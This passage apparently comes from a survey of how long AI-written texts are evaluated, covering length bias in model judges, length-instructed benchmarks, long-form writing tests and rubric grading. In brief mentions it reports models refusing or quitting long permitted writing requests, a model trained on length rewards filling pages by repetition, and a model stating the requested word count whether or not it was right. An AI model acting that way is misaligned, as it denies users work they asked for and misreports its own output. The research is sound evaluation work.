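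Lin and colleagues argue that WildBench is robust to length bias. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B write replies of almost the same average length, 2,965 and 2,983 characters, but rank 33rd and 5th out of 40. Yi-1.5-6B writes the fourth-longest replies but ranks 29th.

These cases show that long replies don't guarantee a high rank. The judge may still favor length, because a weak model could rank a few places higher than it should just by writing long replies. To test for this bias, researchers would have to change the length of a reply while keeping its content the same.

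### When equal length is the wrong comparison

Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their correction relies on the simplifying assumption that users want to compare the two models as if their replies were equally long. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on the request.

Correcting for length works well when the extra text is padding. If two models both name Canberra as Australia's capital and one adds three paragraphs of history, the correction brings the verdict closer to what the user would say. Many AlpacaEval instructions are simple questions like this, which is the best argument for using the correction there.

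The length correction works badly when the request calls for a long text. If a benchmark consisted of essay requests with minimum lengths, and a model met the minimum on half of them, it would win mostly where it wrote enough. Its wins would then correlate with length, and φ would rise. Setting the length term to zero would remove some of the credit for following the instruction. This barely affects AlpacaEval's scores, because so few of its instructions mention length, but researchers who apply the same formula to long-form writing would penalise models that follow length instructions.

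Many requests don't specify a length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* gives the example "Give me information about Coco Gauff", the tennis player. A few sentences could be right for a voice assistant, and several pages for someone preparing a profile. Length-controlled AlpacaEval in effect estimates how well a model would have done if its replies had been as long as GPT-4 Turbo's. Those averaged 2,049 characters, or around 350 words, but that length isn't based on what the user needs.

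Correcting for length is difficult even for ordinary questions, because detail makes a reply both longer and better. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of prompts that call for brief replies, summarises work from 2024 that tried to separate these effects. The earlier work divided a reply's appeal into its information content, which grows with length, and qualities that don't depend on length. It concluded that longer replies win mainly because they contain more information. If so, a correction for length also removes some of the value of that information.

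Users don't always need more information. In *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), however, models that wrote longer answers tended to be correct more often. The paper tested 13 recent models on 413 legal questions written by practising lawyers. An answer counted as correct only if it met every criterion on the lawyers' list and cited valid sources. The rank correlation between the models' answer length and how often they were correct was about 0.7 (1 would mean identical rankings).

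Yet the lawyers' own reference answers averaged 536 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320 words and was fully correct on 38.5% of the questions, while GPT-5.5 averaged about 990 words and was fully correct on 40.0%. Drozdov and colleagues read a sample of the answers and found that much of the extra text was headings, background and undisputed legal points.

The longer answers were better on average, but much of their length was unnecessary. The grading may have encouraged the extra length, since an answer that covers more points has more chances to satisfy each criterion, and irrelevant text doesn't lower its score. An adjustment based on word counts doesn't distinguish the paragraphs a lawyer would have kept from those a lawyer would have cut.

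### Stating the length in the request

Benchmark makers can avoid much of this guesswork by telling the model how long its reply may be. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* does this for two existing benchmarks, creating AlpacaEval-LI and MT-Bench-LI (LI stands for "length-instructed"). Each request in them begins with an added instruction to answer in a certain number of words or fewer.

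The researchers set the limit by collecting replies to the original request from GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large and taking the length of the shortest, which also became the baseline. If the three replies had 310, 240 and 180 words, the limit would be 180 words, and the tested model would have to beat the 180-word reply. AlpacaEval-LI has 802 requests, since the researchers left out the three that already had a limit. MT-Bench-LI has 240, because they gave three different limits to the first turn of each of the 80 questions.

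A program checks the length of each reply, and one that exceeds the limit loses automatically. Otherwise, a GPT-4 judge compares the reply with the baseline as usual. The judge sees the original request without the limit, so it assesses only quality.

Because the baseline is exactly as long as the limit, a reply that obeys the limit cannot be longer than the baseline, and a reply padded past the limit always loses. A judge with a length bias would still favour the baseline over a much shorter reply, so models do best to use most of the allowed length. But the tested model is given the limit before it writes and can adjust what it includes, whereas the regression has to predict how the model would have done at a different length.

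The next table gives results on AlpacaEval-LI. Its last column divides each win rate by the share of replies that kept to the length limit, to show how often those replies won.

| Model | Replies over the limit | Win rate | Win rate of replies within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 49.3% | 29.2% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 35.7% | 59% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 37.0% | 32.9% | 52% |
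| Mistral Large | 17.6% | 28.8% | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.2% | 38.5% | 43% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.0% | 22.5% | 24% |

GPT-4 Turbo broke the length limit almost half the time, and more often when the limit was above 200 words. Llama 3 70B had the highest win rate because it usually kept to the limit. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, however, Lin and colleagues list GPT-4o at 57.5% and Llama 3 70B at 34.4%. GPT-4o's replies were also more likely to win when they kept to the length limit, although these may have been replies to easier requests.

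Neither ranking is wrong, because a user with a strict word limit might prefer Llama 3 70B while one who can trim the text might prefer GPT-4o. The win rate on AlpacaEval-LI reflects both response quality and compliance with the length limit, so readers also need the violation rate to understand a model's score.

The researchers also found that training could prevent most violations. They created pairs of replies in which the reply that had been preferred was now marked as worse because it exceeded a stated length limit. Llama 2 70B broke the limit on 65.8% of requests after ordinary preference training and on 7.1% after training that included these pairs. Its scores on requests without length limits did not fall. The models above had probably seen few such examples, and newer ones may follow limits much better.

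The rule is crude. A reply one word over the limit loses, just as a reply of twice the limit does. The word-counting program also splits contractions such as "don't" in two, so a reply can fail even if an ordinary count would put it within the limit. Both benchmarks set only maximum lengths, mostly under 300 words, and neither includes targets in the thousands of words.

### Length bias in newer judges

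The corrections date from 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo was the usual judge. More recent experiments suggest that the newest judges respond to length differently.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compares two judges from earlier years with five from 2026. It uses 500 questions in mathematics and science, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other. GPT-4 Turbo had padded one of the answers with redundant phrases that added no information. One padded solution, about the price of a magazine, adds "interestingly enough" and repeats the result at the end. The table shows how the share of verdicts for the padded answer changed, in percentage points.

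| Judge | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +13 | +9 |
| GPT-4o | +2 | −4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −4 | −19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1 | −12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −2 | −11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −1 | −18 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1 | −10 |

Padding an answer made GPT-3.5 Turbo more likely to choose it as a judge, but made every judge from 2026 less likely to. The effect on the 2026 judges was small when the worse answer was padded, because they rarely chose that answer anyway. Padding the better answer changed 10 to 19 of every 100 verdicts, beyond those that change by chance when a judge gets the same prompt twice.

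Lukassen and colleagues count this as a bias too, since the padded answer was still meant to be the better one and judges were instructed to ignore length. But padding makes an answer less clear, and clarity was the main difference between the two answers. Without human verdicts on the padded pairs, it's hard to say whether the judges overreacted. The instruction to ignore length may also have made them less likely to reward padding, and the result may not apply to essays, where redundant sentences are harder to spot.

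Judges from 2024 and 2025 varied more. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five of them on 50 pairs of replies in which one reply was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. The bias score is the share of pairs where the judge preferred the longer reply minus the share where it preferred the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude's score is a net difference of only six pairs, so its apparent preference for shorter replies could be due to chance, but the scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are much harder to explain that way.

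Soumik also gave the judges 25 pairs, each made up of a complete answer and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges preferred the complete answer in at least 88% of cases. This could be length bias again for Llama and the Gemini models, but GPT-4o and Claude hadn't favoured the expanded replies, so their preference suggests that they could distinguish useful detail from filler. None of the study's bias-reducing methods, such as having the judge reason step by step or score separate criteria, reduced length bias in every judge.

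People also like long replies, so a judge that always agreed with them would still often prefer the longer one. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of model judges, therefore measures length bias relative to human annotators. Compared with the annotators, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer replies by 11.3 points more and Llama 3.3 70B by 9.9 points more, while two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured them by about two points less. When the annotators called a tie and the judge did not, the judge chose the longer reply 68.7% of the time. That share ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish, so a correction fitted to English replies may not suit other languages.

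In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a study of model judges in medicine, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier experiment in which long replies still received high scores when paired with unrelated questions. They take this as a sign that verbosity can outweigh content for some judges.

Long texts might also make judges less accurate without biasing them towards either reply. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) compared judges' accuracy on shorter and longer texts in six datasets and found no general decline. In one dataset of subjective preferences, some judges were more accurate on the longer texts.

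Together, these results create a problem for reusing the 2024 correction with a new judge. A judge that penalises padding but rewards useful detail can still favour longer replies, in which case the regression will produce a positive φ and the correction will remove credit for the detail. Before applying the correction, benchmark makers could test the judge on padded and shortened versions of the same replies, ideally with human verdicts for comparison, and correct for length only if padded versions win more often than people think they should.

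## Checking long texts against explicit requirements

Stating a length in the request removes some of the guesswork about length, and stating other requirements helps in the same way. Suppose a charity asks for a 4,000-word annual report with eight sections, a case study in each, and the same income figure throughout. A program can count the words and headings. A model can look for the case studies and compare the income figures, which is a much narrower task than judging whether the report is good.

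Long-form instruction following means writing a text of roughly a thousand words or more that meets the stated requirements throughout. The longer the text, the more likely a model is to miss a requirement somewhere. Suppose every section must include a case study, and a model includes one in each section with 95% probability, independently of the others. It will meet the requirement throughout an eight-section text 66% of the time, and throughout a 20-section text 36% of the time.

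### What long writing demands

A 150-word reply needs little planning, but for the annual report the model has to divide 4,000 words between eight sections before writing the first, or it may run out of space or material. It has to repeat the income figure it gave several pages earlier and still include the required case study in the eighth section. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* lists similar demands that arise only in a whole document: overall organisation, consistency between sections, and coverage and depth across subtopics. The model also has to reach the requested length, which has proved surprisingly hard for many models.

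The length of a prompt doesn't determine how long the response should be. A question about whether a 50-page lease allows subletting needs a one-paragraph answer, while a one-line prompt can ask for a novel. WildBench mainly adds length to the prompts, which average 499 tokens, compared with 92 for MT-Bench, according to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025). Lin and colleagues recommend WildBench for testing how models solve problems with long inputs. They also mention that GPT-4 Turbo, one of the chatbots used in WildBench's source conversations, could read 128,000 tokens but write only about 4,000.

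### How little long writing the chat benchmarks contain

Most replies on the open chat benchmarks are short. Replies in the MT-Bench data that researchers use to test judges average 194 tokens, or about 150 words, with a median of 142. AlpacaEval's baseline replies average 2,049 characters, around 350 words, and many models' WildBench replies average about 3,000 characters, around 500 words. Some replies are much longer, such as those to the request for a G20 essay, but they have little effect on a model's overall score.

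These figures come from models from 2023 and 2024, and newer models can write much more. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks for AI agents, answers from August 2026 averaged 23,679 characters for GPT-5.6 Sol, 12,264 for Claude Opus 5 and 6,522 for Hy3, the briefest of 12 models. Those tasks call for detailed answers, so the same models would probably write less for AlpacaEval. Even a 2,000-word answer wouldn't show how well a model follows instructions if the question set no requirements.

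*LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that users explicitly request more than 2,000 words in over 1% of prompts in WildChat, the collection behind WildBench. At that rate, about ten of WildBench's 1,024 tasks would do so. The true number may be higher because WildBench's makers removed easy tasks, but even 30 such tasks would make up only 3% of the score. The 1% figure excludes users who want a long text but don't give a word count.

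### Scoring length with a formula

Bai and colleagues built LongBench-Write to test requests of this kind. It has 120 writing requests, half in English and half in Chinese, for texts such as stories, news reports and academic papers. Every request states a length, from under 500 words to as many as 20,000. If L is the requested length and A the actual length, the length score is:

100 × max(0, 1 − (A/L − 1)/3) if the text is too long

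100 × max(0, 1 − (L/A − 1)/2) if it is too short or exactly right

If a request asks for 4,000 words, a text of 2,000 words has L/A = 2 and scores 50, while a text of 8,000 words has A/L = 2 and scores about 67. Texts that are too short lose more points because Bai and colleagues consider this the more serious fault. The score reaches zero at a third of the requested length or at four times that length. Small deviations lose few points, so a text of 3,600 words still scores 94.

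GPT-4o also grades each text on six qualities, such as coherence and clarity, with instructions to ignore length. The final score is the average of the length and quality scores. The table shows GPT-4o's own results, so GPT-4o graded its own writing.

| Requested words | Requests | Length score | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 500 | 26 | 91.0 | 94.6 |
| 500 to 2,000 | 36 | 91.4 | 93.6 |
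| 2,000 to 4,000 | 31 | 65.5 | 93.0 |
| over 4,000 | 27 | 5.6 | 85.3 |

GPT-4o almost never came close to the longest targets. Its length scores averaged 5.6, so at most three of the 27 texts can have scored 50 or more, the score for half the requested length. Yet the combined score for this group is about 45, because it also counts writing quality, which was high. That score probably overstates how useful 2,000 well-written words would be to a user who needed a 10,000-word report.

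All eight models that Bai and colleagues tested in 2024 stopped at around 2,000 words, even when asked for 30,000. The researchers traced this limit to training. They trained the same model on replies of up to 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words, and the resulting models wrote at most about 600, 900 and 1,800 words.

The limit applied to a single reply. When a program had GPT-4o plan the paragraphs of a long text, with a word count for each, and then write them one at a time, its length score on the longest requests rose from 5.6 to 86.8. Its quality score also rose slightly, although the texts were sometimes repetitive. Results for single replies therefore don't carry over to a product that plans and writes in stages.

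### LIFEBench

*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on a wider range of lengths. Its 360 tasks, in English and Chinese, cover open questions, summaries, reasoning problems and creative writing. It combines each task with ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words, and three kinds of instruction (exactly, at most or at least that many words), for a total of 10,800 requests.

For exact lengths, the score depends on the deviation D = (A − L)/L, which is −0.5 for a text half as long as requested:

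100 × e^(5D) if the text is too short

100 × e^(−2D) if it is too long or exactly right

This formula is much stricter than LongBench-Write's. For a 4,000-word request, a 2,000-word text scores 8 instead of 50, and an 8,000-word text scores 14 instead of 67. A text only 10% too short scores 61.

On exact lengths, 23 of the 26 models scored below 60. A text can score that low after missing its target by little more than 10%, so the average deviation is easier to interpret. It was 31% for GPT-4o, 28% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13% for o3-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model, which had the highest score at 75.4. Long targets were much harder than short ones, and no model consistently scored above 40 on requests for 4,096 words or more.

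Nineteen models scored above 90 on maximum-length requirements, which a model can meet by writing very little. Only six scored above 90 on minimum-length requirements.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the models' output with the limits that vendors advertise. They asked each model for at least 32,768 words, or for roughly as much as its output limit allowed if that was less. Only seven models, all from the Claude and Qwen families, met the target, even when counting only the longest tenth of each model's outputs. Most of the others stopped far below their advertised limits. An output limit is a maximum, so the vendors' claims weren't necessarily false, but someone choosing a model to write a 20,000-word manual can't rely on the advertised limit.

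In some of the failures, models refused or stopped early. When asked for 8,192 words, they did so in more than 10% of cases on average, for example by saying that they couldn't write so much. The requests may be part of the problem. LIFEBench applies every length to every task, so it asks for 8,192-word answers to questions that nobody would want answered at that length, and for 16-word summaries of documents with more than 10,000 words.

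Long inputs made length harder to control. Of the 26 models, 19 did worst on summaries, which have by far the longest inputs. To test whether input length was the cause, Zhang and colleagues cut the same documents to different sizes and asked the models to continue each one. The length scores of 21 models fell as the input grew.

### Building tasks together with their checks

A word count measures only the length of a text. Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025) designed *LongWeave* to check content almost as reliably. They start with the facts that a correct answer must contain and build the request around them, rather than writing a request first and then deciding how to grade it.

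In the sales report task, for instance, a program generates a table of transactions, writes questions about it and calculates the answers. The tested model receives the table and the questions and must write a report that answers every question. A judge model then finds each answer in the report and compares it with the calculated one, so it doesn't need to analyse the sales data or rate the report subjectively. For longer targets, the program generates more transactions and questions, which gives the report more to cover.

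LongWeave has seven tasks of this kind:

| Task | What the model writes | What the check compares |
|---|---|---|
| Code fixing | a program without its style faults | whether it runs and follows the style rules |
| Biography | a life story with every listed fact | each fact |
| Sales report | a report that answers set questions | each calculated answer |
| News article | an article with every given statement, in corrected style | each corrected statement |
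| Dictionary | a long list with one entry at a set position | the entry and its position |
| State machine | each step of a rule-driven process | every step |
| Paragraph ordering | shuffled paragraphs in their original order | the order |

Each task has versions for outputs of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, with 200 samples of each. When a task has several measures, the score is their harmonic mean, which stays low if any of them is low. A report that covers 90% of the questions but answers only 30% correctly scores 45, while an ordinary average would give 60.

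In tests of 23 models, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, had the highest average score, 54.6. It scored 63.9 on the shortest outputs and 42.3 on the longest, while GPT-4o fell from 56.2 to 25.0. The longer versions also contain more facts and calculations, so the lower scores reflect both the added length and the larger task.

LongWeave compared the standard versions of two Qwen2.5 models with versions that can read a million tokens. The million-token versions did slightly better on outputs of up to 4,000 tokens but worse at 8,000.

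The researchers examined 1,400 outputs from one model, Qwen3-32B, to see how it failed. In 30% of the failures, it followed the easy parts of the instructions and ignored the harder ones. In another 17%, it kept reasoning until it had too little space left for the answer. Invented facts accounted for only 2%, and most of the texts contained no false statement that a reader could have spotted.

The results of LongWeave's checks still depend on which model carries them out. Six judge models graded texts by Llama 3.1 8B. Their scores ranged only from 57.9 to 60.7 on biographies, but from 10.4 to 28.9 on news articles and from 0.8 to 51.6 on code fixing. Four of the judges gave almost the same total, about 30 to 32, partly because their differences on individual tasks cancelled out. Most judges appear to agree more on whether a text contains a fact than on whether a sentence follows a style guide.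 The default judge, Qwen2.5-72B, also had the highest score of any tested model on news articles. Its lead was only about a point and may be due to chance, but self-preference could have contributed.

### Running the same request several times

LIFEBench and LongWeave test many requests but don't focus on whether a model performs equally well when the same request is repeated. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran each request five times to measure length volatility, the variation in length between runs. They asked for 5 to 500 chapters or sections of a story, diary, code library or similar text, with a minimum length for each.

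Relative volatility is the standard deviation of the lengths of a model's answers to the same request, divided by their average length. Suppose a model answers a 4,000-word request with texts of 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 5,000 and 6,000 words. The average is 4,000 and the standard deviation is 1,414, so the volatility is 35%. The benchmark's separate accuracy measure compares the average length with the target, so this model would score 100% even though only one of its five texts had the requested length.

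The next table shows results for 100 sections. The published accuracies imply a target of 20,000 words.

| Model | Average words | Volatility | Average sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 176 | 1.9% | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 959 | 33.9% | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,198 | 8.6% | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,854 | 2.2% | 20.7 |
| LongWriter-8B | 6,320 | 45.4% | 45 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest volatility because it stopped after two sections every time. This is the kind of false stability that He and colleagues warn about, so volatility is informative only for models that come reasonably close to the target. LongWriter-8B, which Bai and colleagues trained on long texts, wrote the most but was also the least predictable. With only five runs, any of these percentages could easily be off by a third.

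No model completed a request for more than 50 sections. Some stopped early with a polite closing remark, while others wrote the first few sections and skipped to the last. He and colleagues also gave certain sections extra requirements, such as including a keyword or starting with a given letter. In texts of 500 sections, 100 sections had such requirements, and no model met them in more than 40. Many models probably never reached the later sections, so this result is poor evidence of whether they would have remembered the requirements.

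All of these models are old by 2026 standards, but the case for repeated runs doesn't depend on them. With only one long text per request, an evaluator can't tell a model that always writes 4,000 words from one that sometimes does.

### What newer models do with a stated length

Newer models reach long targets much more often. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) ran LongBench-Write on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. These models scored between 83 and 88 for length, compared with 65 for GPT-4o in 2024.

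The same study divided actual length by requested length for 180 stories, with requests ranging from 1,000 to 12,000 words. A ratio of 1 means the story was exactly as long as requested.

| Model | 1,000 to 4,000 words | 8,000 to 12,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.39 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.19 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.12 | 0.37 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 came within 10% of the longest targets on average, but GPT-5.4 overshot the shorter ones by more. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratio of actual to target length averages about 0.99 across all the stories because its short stories ran over and its long ones stopped little more than halfway. The models could output at most 16,384 tokens, or about 12,000 words, so any that used some of those tokens for reasoning may have run out on the longest stories.

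The latest results suggest that some models now write past length limits. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models ten to twelve documents about an invented military crisis and asked for a planning brief of at most 3,000 words. It cut off anything beyond the limit before grading.

| Model | Briefs over 3,000 words | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 50 | 2,333 |
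| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 30 | 2,034 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 23 of 30 | 3,315 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27 of 30 | 3,654 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 30 | 5,239 |

Thirteen of the 20 models exceeded the limit at least once. Without a limit, GPT-6 Astra averaged 7,084 words, more than three times the length of the longest texts that 2024 models could write in one reply. It therefore shortened its briefs considerably to stay within the limit, whereas Gemini 3.8 Flash exceeded it by 75% on average.

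The only penalty for exceeding the word limit was that the researchers cut off the excess text. Muse Spark 1.3 had the best content score even though most of its briefs were too long, and GPT-6 Astra came fifth. A user with a form that accepts 3,000 words might prefer GPT-6 Astra's complete brief to one without an ending.

### Teaching models to count

Models miss length targets partly because they don't accurately track how much they have written. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues asked models to state the word count at the end of their texts, and GLM-4-9B repeated the requested number whether or not it was right. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three small models estimate the length of their own summaries, and the errors grew as the summaries got longer.

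They then had a program insert a running count after each sentence. For government report summaries of 100 to 400 words, Qwen3-8B's average error fell from 61 words to 21, with almost no change in quality. But when answering general questions, the models sometimes filled the space with weaker material and needed further training to avoid this. The experiment didn't cover texts of thousands of words.

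*LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to count the words in their own texts and rewarded them for hitting the requested length. Counting practice alone made little difference, but it made the reward more effective. Training with both raised Qwen2.5-7B's LIFEBench score from 53.8 to 80.6.

That is higher than o3-mini's 75.4 in the original LIFEBench study, but the two scores aren't comparable because *LARFT* left out targets of 4,000 words or more. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.8 on this shortened test, compared with 37.3 on exact lengths in the original. Readers need to know the range of targets and the scoring formula to interpret a published length score.

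### Passing the checks with a poor text

The main argument for explicit requirements is that they make grading repeatable. A word-counting program returns the same number every time, in a fraction of a second, regardless of the model's style. Such checks are also good at finding omissions. In MA-Bench, a judge model compared each brief with a list of points that experts thought it should contain. At least 60% of the missed points were absent from the brief, and a reader without the list can easily overlook such omissions when the prose is fluent.

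Generating the texts takes much more compute than checking them. A full run of LIFEBench calls for about 18 million words from each model, and a full run of LongWeave calls for about 21 million tokens. Repeating every request five times would raise these totals to about 90 million words and 105 million tokens.

A more serious objection is that a text can pass a check and still be poor. In the *POLARIS* study, LongWriter-Zero-32B, which was trained with rewards for both length and quality, came closer on average to the longest length targets than GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, with a length ratio of 1.03. But it filled many pages by repeating itself. On a quality scale that deducts points for faults and can fall below zero, its longest stories averaged −41, while stories by human authors averaged 71. By contrast, *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) reports that the same model scored highest of eleven models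 on LongBench-Write for both length and quality.

Training on a length check can also make writing worse. In *LARFT*, rewarding Llama 3.1 8B for length alone raised its length score on LongBench-Write from 65 to 90 but lowered its quality score from 63 to 59. The drop is small, but a developer who tracked only the length score would have missed it. A version also trained on counting scored 95 for length and 62 for quality.

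The requirements may also differ from those that users care about. LongWeave's biographies, sales reports and news articles resemble real work, but its dictionary task asks for long lists of random-looking entries, and few people want a chapter whose first word starts with a set letter. Such tasks can still be useful for diagnosis, because a model that can't put one entry in the right place may well drop a required paragraph from a report. But LongWeave's total score gives the dictionary task the same weight as the news article task, so its ranking of models can differ from their ranking on the tasks a particular user needs. DeepSeek-R1, which ranked first overall, scored 60.1 on dictionaries and 30.6 on news articles.

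A benchmark for long texts therefore needs one score for the stated requirements and another for quality, and how it combines them affects the result. On LongBench-Write, GPT-4o's longest texts score 5.6 for length and 85.3 for quality, and the average is 45. A harmonic mean like LongWeave's would be about 10, and multiplying the two scores as fractions, as Rajendhran and colleagues do, gives about 5 out of 100. Of the three methods, only the average lets good prose make up for a text that is far shorter than requested.

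## Grading long texts with rubrics and model judges

For LongBench-Write's quality score, GPT-4o grades every text on the same six qualities, whether it is a short story or an academic paper. A rubric is a list of criteria, often written for one request, that gives the judge something more specific to look for. WildBench's checklists are rubrics, but its judge only reads them as guidance. In full rubric grading, the judge gives a verdict on each criterion, and a formula turns the verdicts into a score.

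For the charity's annual report, someone might write four criteria and give each a weight:

- Every section contains a case study (3 points).
- The income figure is the same throughout (5 points).
- The report explains why donations fell (4 points).
- A donor with no knowledge of accounting could follow it (2 points).

The judge then reads the report and decides whether it meets each criterion. If the judge finds two different income figures and nothing else wrong, the report earns 9 of the 14 points, or 64%. Some rubrics use a grade for each criterion instead of a yes or no, and some weight all criteria equally.

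### Who writes the criteria

General criteria such as clarity fit any text, but the judge has to work out what they mean for a particular kind, such as an annual report. Criteria written for a single request can spell this out. *The BIGGEN BENCH* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2025) gives each of its 765 tasks its own criterion and describes what earns each score from 1 to 5. People wrote about half of the tasks, GPT-4 drafted the rest from those examples, and the researchers cross-checked them all.

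Writing criteria by hand takes time, so *WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to generate five for each writing request. Each criterion has a name, a description and an explanation of the scoring levels. The judge grades the text from 1 to 10 on every criterion, and the final score is the plain average. The first version, from March 2025, had 1,239 requests, and the later conference version has 1,000.

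To test the method, the researchers had people compare two replies to each of 300 requests, then checked how often a judge chose the reply people preferred. The table shows the results from the first version.

| Criteria | ChatGPT-4o as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Same for all requests | 69% | 65% |
| Written for each domain | 40% | 59% |
| Generated for each request | 79% | 87% |

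Each figure could be off by about five points, but criteria generated for each request clearly did best. Although experts had designed the domain criteria, these did worse than the general ones. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the variety of requests within a domain. For instance, a criterion about citing market data suits an investment analysis but not a thank-you letter to investors.

Wu and colleagues also trained a small model, called a critic, to grade texts cheaply. It agreed with people 83% of the time in the paper's first version and 84% in the published one. But it may do worse on new requests, because the published version learned from about 155,000 scores by Claude 3.7, all on WritingBench's own requests and criteria. Claude 3.7 also wrote the criteria, and its two versions lead the published ranking, with 7.91 and 7.85 against 7.70 for DeepSeek-R1. Claude may have been the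 best writer, but we can't tell from this ranking because it depends on Claude's criteria and scoring.

As a further argument for their method, Wu and colleagues used the critic to select the better half of 24,000 training texts. A small Qwen model trained on that half rose from 7.43 to 8.49 on WritingBench, but the same model trained on all the texts scored 8.46, so the selection added almost nothing. They also acknowledge that their method is less precise for complicated length requirements, such as separate word counts for each section, which a program can check exactly.

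Experts can write criteria that a general model might not produce, but their work is expensive. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 medical conversations in HealthBench, nearly ten per conversation. The survey describes cost as the fundamental limit of this approach.

*Xpertbench* (2026) uses 15 to 40 weighted expert checkpoints per task and shows the judge examples that experts have scored. It warns that with AI-written criteria, a judge may reward texts for resembling its own style rather than for professional merit. In *ProfBench* (2025), working chemists, physicists, consultants and financiers wrote the criteria, and only 3% of these concern style. GPT-5 scored highest, at 65.9%.

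*ExpertLongBench* (2025) grades long professional documents using an expert checklist and a human-written reference document. GPT-4o extracts the part of the reference that corresponds to each checklist item, so the grader has a reference answer for each one.

Benchmark makers who can't afford to have experts write a rubric for every request can test generated rubrics against a few expert ones. *Rubricon* (2026) does this by scoring the same replies with both kinds of rubric and comparing the rankings.

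### Scoring what a reply leaves out

*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) introduces GAMUT, which measures how complete factual answers are. It has 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. One question asks what dish is in the picture, what its key ingredients are and how to prepare it. The answers are several paragraphs long, but measuring completeness is also a problem for texts of thousands of words.

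A simple list of required facts would be unfair to many answers. If someone asks which traditional dishes use an ingredient, two answers can name different dishes and be equally good. A recipe must also give its steps in the right order. Chen and colleagues found that 98% of GAMUT's questions involve at least one such complication. They therefore first describe a good answer in a structured form, then use fixed rules to break that description into separate checks.

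Suppose a rubric lists seven acceptable dishes. One check is whether the answer names at least two of them, and seven less important checks each give credit for naming a particular dish. Naming a dish that isn't on the list doesn't affect the score.

The judge decides whether the answer meets each check, partly meets it, omits the information or contradicts it. With M, P, S and C as the numbers of these four verdicts, the score is:

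(M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

If an answer meets six checks, partly meets two and omits two, it scores 7/10, or 0.70. If it gets one of the omitted facts wrong instead, it scores 5/11, or 0.45. A wrong guess therefore lowers the score more than an omission does. GAMUT applies the formula separately to essential, valuable and background information, then weights the three results at 60%, 30% and 10%.

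Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 58.7%. It omitted the information for 29.2% of the checks and contradicted 4.1%. GPT-4o, a much older model, contradicted only 3.4% but omitted 54.3%, and scored 34.2%. Counting only false statements would have hidden most of the difference between them. Models omitted some information because they didn't recognise the object in the photograph. When the question named the object, Gemini's score rose to 73.7% and GPT-4o's to 56.5%.

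The choice of judge made little difference to the rankings. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked all 14 tested models in the same order, and their scores differed by at most 1.8 points. Qwen3-VL, a weaker judge, gave scores about 4 to 11 points higher but ranked the models in mostly the same order.

However, Gemini 3.1 Pro also drafted the questions and rubrics, and Gemini models took three of the top four places. Human annotators revised the drafts over several rounds, but the rubrics may still favour facts that Gemini models tend to mention. Changing the judge can't reveal such a bias, because every judge uses the same rubrics. Rubrics drafted by another model would be a better test.

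### Judges against experts on long texts

Most tests of model judges use replies of a few hundred tokens. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* introduces LongJudgeBench, a set of 1,944 judging tasks on texts that average about 9,250 tokens, or around 7,000 words. Each task comes with a judgement from human experts or trained annotators, and accuracy is how often the model judge agrees with that judgement.

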